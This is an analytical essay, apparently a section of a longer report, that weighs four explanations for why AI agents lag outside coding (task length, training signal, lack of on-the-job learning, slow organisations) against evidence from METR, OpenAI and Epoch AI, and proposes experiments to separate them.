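Suppliers told Barber and Denain that they could find experts to write practice tasks easily enough. The hard part was managing the experts and checking their work, including whether they had secretly used a language model to write the tasks. Money may therefore not be what limits the supply of good tasks.

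## Is the lag due to difficulty, missing training signal, or something else?

A shortage of good practice tasks is one possible reason agents outside coding fell so far behind the promises. People who build or study agents have offered at least three others, and some accept more than one. Each explanation implies a prediction that the others don't, and several results from the autumn of 2026 allow a partial test.

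### Four explanations

Ord's half-life argument is that agents fail at long tasks because of the length itself. At each step, the agent has a small chance of making an error it doesn't repair, so a longer task gives it more chances to fail, even if it has no special weakness at long tasks. On this view, agents will finish longer jobs of every kind as their error rates fall.

Another explanation is that companies trained agents mainly on work that a program can grade. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reinforcement learning produced gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Naam points out that benchmarks favour the same clear-cut tasks because their makers also need to grade results automatically. Benchmark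 scores could therefore rise quickly while agents stayed poor at much office work.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks the main problem is that models don't learn on the job. In a June 2025 essay, he described spending about a hundred hours building language model tools for tasks such as tidying up transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models at about five out of ten and found no good way to help them improve. A new human editor might start at the same level, but would notice what Patel changed and gradually learn his taste. Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners. Each student tries once before the teacher writes instructions for the next, so no student gets to practise, however good the instructions become.

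Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in an interview with Patel that October. He said agents could not yet do the work of an employee or an intern, partly because you can't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He thought fixing this and their other weaknesses, including poor computer use, would take about a decade.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) look for the main bottleneck outside the models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They observed there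 that adoption in some fields lags decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons. On this view, many AI executives promise too much because they ignore such obstacles.

### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations predict disappointing products in 2025, so the disappointment can't tell us which is right. The table shows where they differ.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't | What would count against it |
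|---|---|---|
| Length | Success depends on the number of dependent steps, whatever the work | Agents finish long tasks of one kind but fail short ones of another |
| Training signal | Of two equally long tasks, agents do better on the kind that a program could grade in training | Agents do equally well on both |
| No learning on the job | Agents can match a newcomer but not an experienced employee, and practice doesn't close the gap | An agent keeps getting better at one job for months without retraining |
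| Slow organisations | Agents do well on real work when someone tries them, but few organisations use them | Agents fail even where staff use them eagerly |

The claim in the last row is stronger than any that Kapoor and colleagues make. They mainly explain why AI changes society slowly, and they don't say that agents already work well. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, which fits the training-signal explanation.

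Their complaint about executives also suggests a simpler possibility, that the agents were about as good as anyone should have expected and only the promises were wrong. Devin's poor results in outside trials, for example, matched the benchmark score that Cognition had published. More realistic promises would have prevented the disappointment, but overpromising doesn't explain why agents improved so much faster at coding than at other work.

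### Work that only people can grade

In METR's November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks, where a program can check the code or measure how much faster it has become. Some of these tasks would take a person more than a day.

Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, METR asked them to design new tests of what AI systems can do, and its own researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

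The evaluation task can't separate the explanations, because nearly all of them predict that a model would fail at it. Designing a good test is a long job, and no program can grade the result. It also helps to know which tests METR already has, what went wrong with them and what its researchers want to learn next. A new employee would learn this over several months, but a model starts without it.

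The philosophy task is more informative. Reading an argument and scoring it takes far fewer dependent steps than a day of programming, and it requires no knowledge of METR. If length were the main obstacle, models should have done better on this task than on the coding tasks. Their failure suggests that length isn't the only cause and supports the training-signal explanation, though this is one task in one report.

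The coding results are also compatible with Patel's explanation. METR measures how long each task takes skilled people who are new to it, and a model that matches them has got as far as Patel would expect.

Models are also improving at judgment tasks. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can be acceptable without being worth using. Either way, the improvement rules out the strictest version of the training-signal explanation, that agents improve only at work a program can grade. Some skill may carry over from coding, or companies may have started training on judgment tasks with another model grading the work. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to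 establish.

### The same code, graded twice

In August 2025, METR graded the same work in two ways, which avoided the doubt about causes that comes with comparing different tasks. It gave 18 real tasks from open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed whole solutions as a project's maintainers would, and found none they could accept without further work. Typical faults were too few new tests, missing documentation and poor formatting.

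The two grades differ for the same agent on the same task, so task length cannot explain the gap. Slow organisations can't explain it either, because the code itself was unfinished. The result fits the training-signal explanation well, because rewarding a model for passing tests gives it no incentive to write documentation that the tests don't check.

However, a stricter examiner gives anybody lower marks, so a gap alone doesn't prove that training caused it. The kinds of fault are better evidence. Developers routinely use programs that check formatting in less than a second. If Claude neglected formatting anyway, the likely reason is that its training didn't reward it. The lag may therefore depend on what companies chose to grade, and some of the weaknesses could be easy to fix.

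Patel's explanation also accounts for part of the result. Every project has its own customs about tests and documentation, and regular contributors know them without looking them up. METR's comparison doesn't show whether the model was never rewarded for following such customs or never had a chance to learn them. The result is also old and comes from a small sample, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far weaker than the agents of late 2026.

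### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has some of the best data on what agents do in real work, because its researchers use them constantly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers chose which tasks to hand to the agents, and their choices may have changed between the two months. The figures exaggerate the agents' progress if researchers got better at picking suitable tasks, and understate it if they began handing over harder tasks as the agents improved.

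Slow adoption can't explain failures by agents that people are already using. OpenAI's researchers are among the keenest users of agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. These researchers understand the technology and have little reason to resist it, yet their agents failed more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours.

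#### Is length enough to explain the failures?

The best public models METR measured reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours. If OpenAI's agents had matched that, and their success rate had fallen with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's, they should have completed about 80% of three-hour tasks, or over 90% with a constant hazard rate. They completed 46%. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify.

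The agents failed at short tasks much more often than length alone would predict. If each agent had a constant hazard rate, as in Ord's first model, and completed 46% of three-hour tasks, its 80% horizon would be about 50 minutes. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes. A mixture of work that suits agents and work that doesn't, like the earlier example of web design and database tasks, would produce this pattern.

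Naam takes such gaps as evidence that forecasts based on METR's work are wrong. The forecast was 133 times OpenAI's figure in the comparison that used the best model available in September, and still 33 times higher when he compared estimates for the same models.

Naam discusses the objection that some real research tasks may be impossible. METR's tasks usually have a known solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. Even a small share of such tasks would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at all. Impossible tasks would help to explain the 12-minute figure, but they wouldn't make length a better explanation, because an impossible task can be short.

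#### Does ease of checking predict what agents do well?

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

At first sight, the training-signal explanation does not fit this order. Serving code is easy to verify because a developer can compare its output with that of a slower version known to be correct, then measure its speed. Monitoring a training run seems to require more judgment, because it involves watching the run's progress and deciding whether something looks wrong.

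The order makes more sense given how quickly and cheaply an agent could practise each kind of work. A company that has trained many models has records of past runs and knows how each one ended. It could show an agent the first half of a record, ask whether anything was wrong, and check the answer against the second half. Testing the code that serves a model to users may require many expensive chips, and some faults appear only when many people use the system at once. Practising on this code is therefore slow and expensive, even though it is easy to check in principle. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it trained its agents on either kind of work, so this is only a possible defence of the explanation.

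The other explanations account for this difference at least as well. An agent that watches a run can misread one measurement and still get the next one right, whereas a change to serving code has to fit everything around it. Serving code also belongs to a large private system that experienced engineers know well but that is new to the model in each session. Task length, learning on the job and the cost of practice all favour monitoring, so we can't tell from two percentages which matters most. The percentages do show that it is too simple to say agents are good at whatever a program can check.

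Other evidence points the same way. A program can score visual computer use, yet agents had much shorter time horizons for it than for software. Thomas Kwa of METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Anyone can check whether there is coffee in the cup, so grading difficulty is unlikely to be the main problem. The agent also has to see and handle physical objects, which none of the four explanations covers.

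### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the work against a rubric of what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over.

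The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if it had come from a colleague. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so the score doesn't mean that Epoch is 65% of the way to automating the work.

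Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The phrase "on any task" makes the models look slightly worse than they are. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. If Epoch drops each task that a model masters, models will always fail the remaining tasks.

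#### The recurring faults

In the November trial, models working on research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

In October, for example, such faults combined when GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. A quick look at the empty answers should have exposed the mistake. Instead, it reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. That was a failure of judgment, because an experienced researcher would suspect the setup before announcing a discovery.

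In another task, Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a new graphic. The result was so full of information that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart. Making a single graphic is a short task, so length is unlikely to explain this failure.

The graphic is also a problem for Patel's explanation, but a smaller one. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples, which are part of what a new designer would learn from. But no one told it that an earlier draft was too crowded, and examples of finished charts don't show what the designer left out. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples, as the training-signal explanation predicts.

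Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but they scored 17 points apart on tasks from Epoch's own work. Both models had the same tasks, so the length of the work and the organisation's habits can't explain the gap. The models or their training differ in some way that ordinary benchmarks miss. Anthropic may have done more training on this kind of work, but Epoch's scores alone can't show that.

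#### Why 82% of the requirements can mean no finished tasks

The rubric also shows that a job can be demanding without being long. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). At 65% per requirement, it will succeed about 1% of the time. This is the same arithmetic as error compounding over steps, applied to requirements.

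An automatic test usually checks only some of what a customer wants, so an agent has fewer ways to fail it. That could explain part of the gap between agents' results on benchmarks and on real work, even if agents were equally good at every requirement.

Late-2025 results from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects, show both problems. The best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. According to the benchmark's breakdown of failures, cited in a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, the work was below professional quality in 45.6% of failures and incomplete or malformed in 35.7%. Losing track of a long job could explain many of the incomplete projects, but a finished project of poor quality needs another explanation. The figures are too old to describe current agents.

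### How well each explanation fits

Task length explains part of the lag. METR and several other groups have found that agents fail more often on longer tasks of the same kind. But length can't explain why models can complete a day's worth of programming but misjudge a philosophical argument. Even within software, Nguyen and Fithian found that length didn't consistently predict difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

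Differences in training signal best explain why coding pulled ahead of other work, why code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable, and why the models Epoch tested did worst where the work was least defined. But this explanation can be stretched to fit almost any result. When agents do badly at a task that is easy to check, its defenders can say that companies never trained on the task or that practice was too expensive, and nobody can test those claims without a list of what companies trained on.

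The evidence for Patel's explanation is mostly indirect, because METR and Epoch tested models on separate tasks rather than following them in one job for months. The shops come closest to that kind of test. Claudius agreed to stop offering discounts but resumed within days, and Luna lost track of its own attendance policy, whereas an employee who had to be told twice would probably remember. But these agents ran on older models, and their harnesses may have stored or retrieved their notes badly. Anthropic also changed Claudius's tools and instructions along the way, so Claudius's better results later don't show whether the agent itself learned anything.

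A lack of memory can't be the whole answer either. A person with no memory of last week could still see that a chart was too crowded. Patel's examples were mostly short chores, on which the models did a five-out-of-ten job the first time. He is right that they should have improved with practice, but a lack of memory doesn't explain why their first attempts were mediocre.

Slow organisations are a better explanation for low adoption than for agents failing at tasks. Even if an agent could do a job well, a bank would need time to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, connect it to old systems and satisfy regulators. This may be one reason why only 11% of organisations in Deloitte's 2025 survey had agents in real operation. But businesses, including some outside the software industry, adopted coding agents quickly, which shows that organisations can move fast when a product works. Code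 was also unusually easy to start with, because developers already review each other's changes and can undo a bad one.

Kapoor and colleagues provide some of the evidence against the strong version of the organisational explanation. In a project called CRUX, they had leading agents write research papers. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers, even though no regulator or cautious manager had stood in the agents' way. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of task length from that of a missing training signal, because a research paper takes a long time to produce and no program can grade it.

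### How the causes reinforce one another

The explanations are easier to separate in a table than in practice, because each problem can make the others worse.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. They also produce few successful runs, so training has little to reinforce. Observers may therefore blame poor results entirely on the difficulty of long tasks, when better training might prevent some of the failures.

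Learning on the job also requires a feedback signal. A new employee improves because a manager points out mistakes and customers complain. An agent with a perfect memory would still need a way to identify which attempts had gone well. In Epoch's trial, models preferred their own work to better work by people. A model with that bias would record its poor drafts as successes, and if a company used it to grade other models' work in training, those models could learn the same poor judgment.

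Organisations that don't let agents touch their systems limit the supply of training data, because they produce no records of agents working there, including their mistakes and the corrections. Agents then stay unreliable at that kind of work, which gives these organisations a good reason to keep them out. Coding got out of this cycle early because developers could try an unreliable agent at little risk and throw away what it got wrong.

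Because these causes are linked, we can't assign each one a fixed share of the lag. For example, if a company created a good training signal for a certain job, agents might repair more of their mistakes, which would also make them better at long versions of that job.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

The most useful comparison would use equally long tasks that differ only in how easily a program could grade them during training. Researchers could choose two kinds of work unfamiliar to a model and prepare short and long versions of each. They would then train one copy of the model with automatic grading on the first kind and another copy with automatic grading on the second. Because each kind would be graded for one copy and ungraded for the other, a difference between graded and ungraded work could not simply mean that one kind was easier.

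The table shows what the results might look like. I have invented the percentages to illustrate the patterns.

| If the cause is | Short, graded | Short, ungraded | Long, graded | Long, ungraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Training signal only | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Both, and length weakens the signal | 90% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

In the last row, automatic grading adds 30 percentage points on short tasks but only 10 on long ones, because the model rarely completes a long task during training and so has few successes to learn from.

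Tasks that take a person the same time can need very different numbers of tool calls, as Khanal and colleagues' document and software tasks did. A fair comparison of equally long tasks would therefore match them by the number of dependent steps rather than by human working time.

The researchers would also have to hide the automatic checks from the agent during the final test, for both kinds of work. If the agent could run tests only on the graded tasks, better results there might come from repairing more errors as it worked rather than from having learned more in training.

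Testing Patel's explanation would require a longer experiment. One agent could do the same job for three months, with a manager correcting its mistakes, while its model and harness stayed the same. On the last day, a fresh copy of the agent would do the same work with only the company's written instructions. If the two did equally well, the first agent would have learned nothing from three months of corrections. A new employee's improvement in the same job under the same manager would show how much there was to learn.

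To measure how the organisation of work affects an agent's results, a company could give the same agent to two similar departments and let only one reorganise its work around the agent. The company would have to count the jobs finished correctly and the hours staff spent checking the agent's work. Counting how often people used the agent would measure only activity, as Salesforce's "agentic work units" do.
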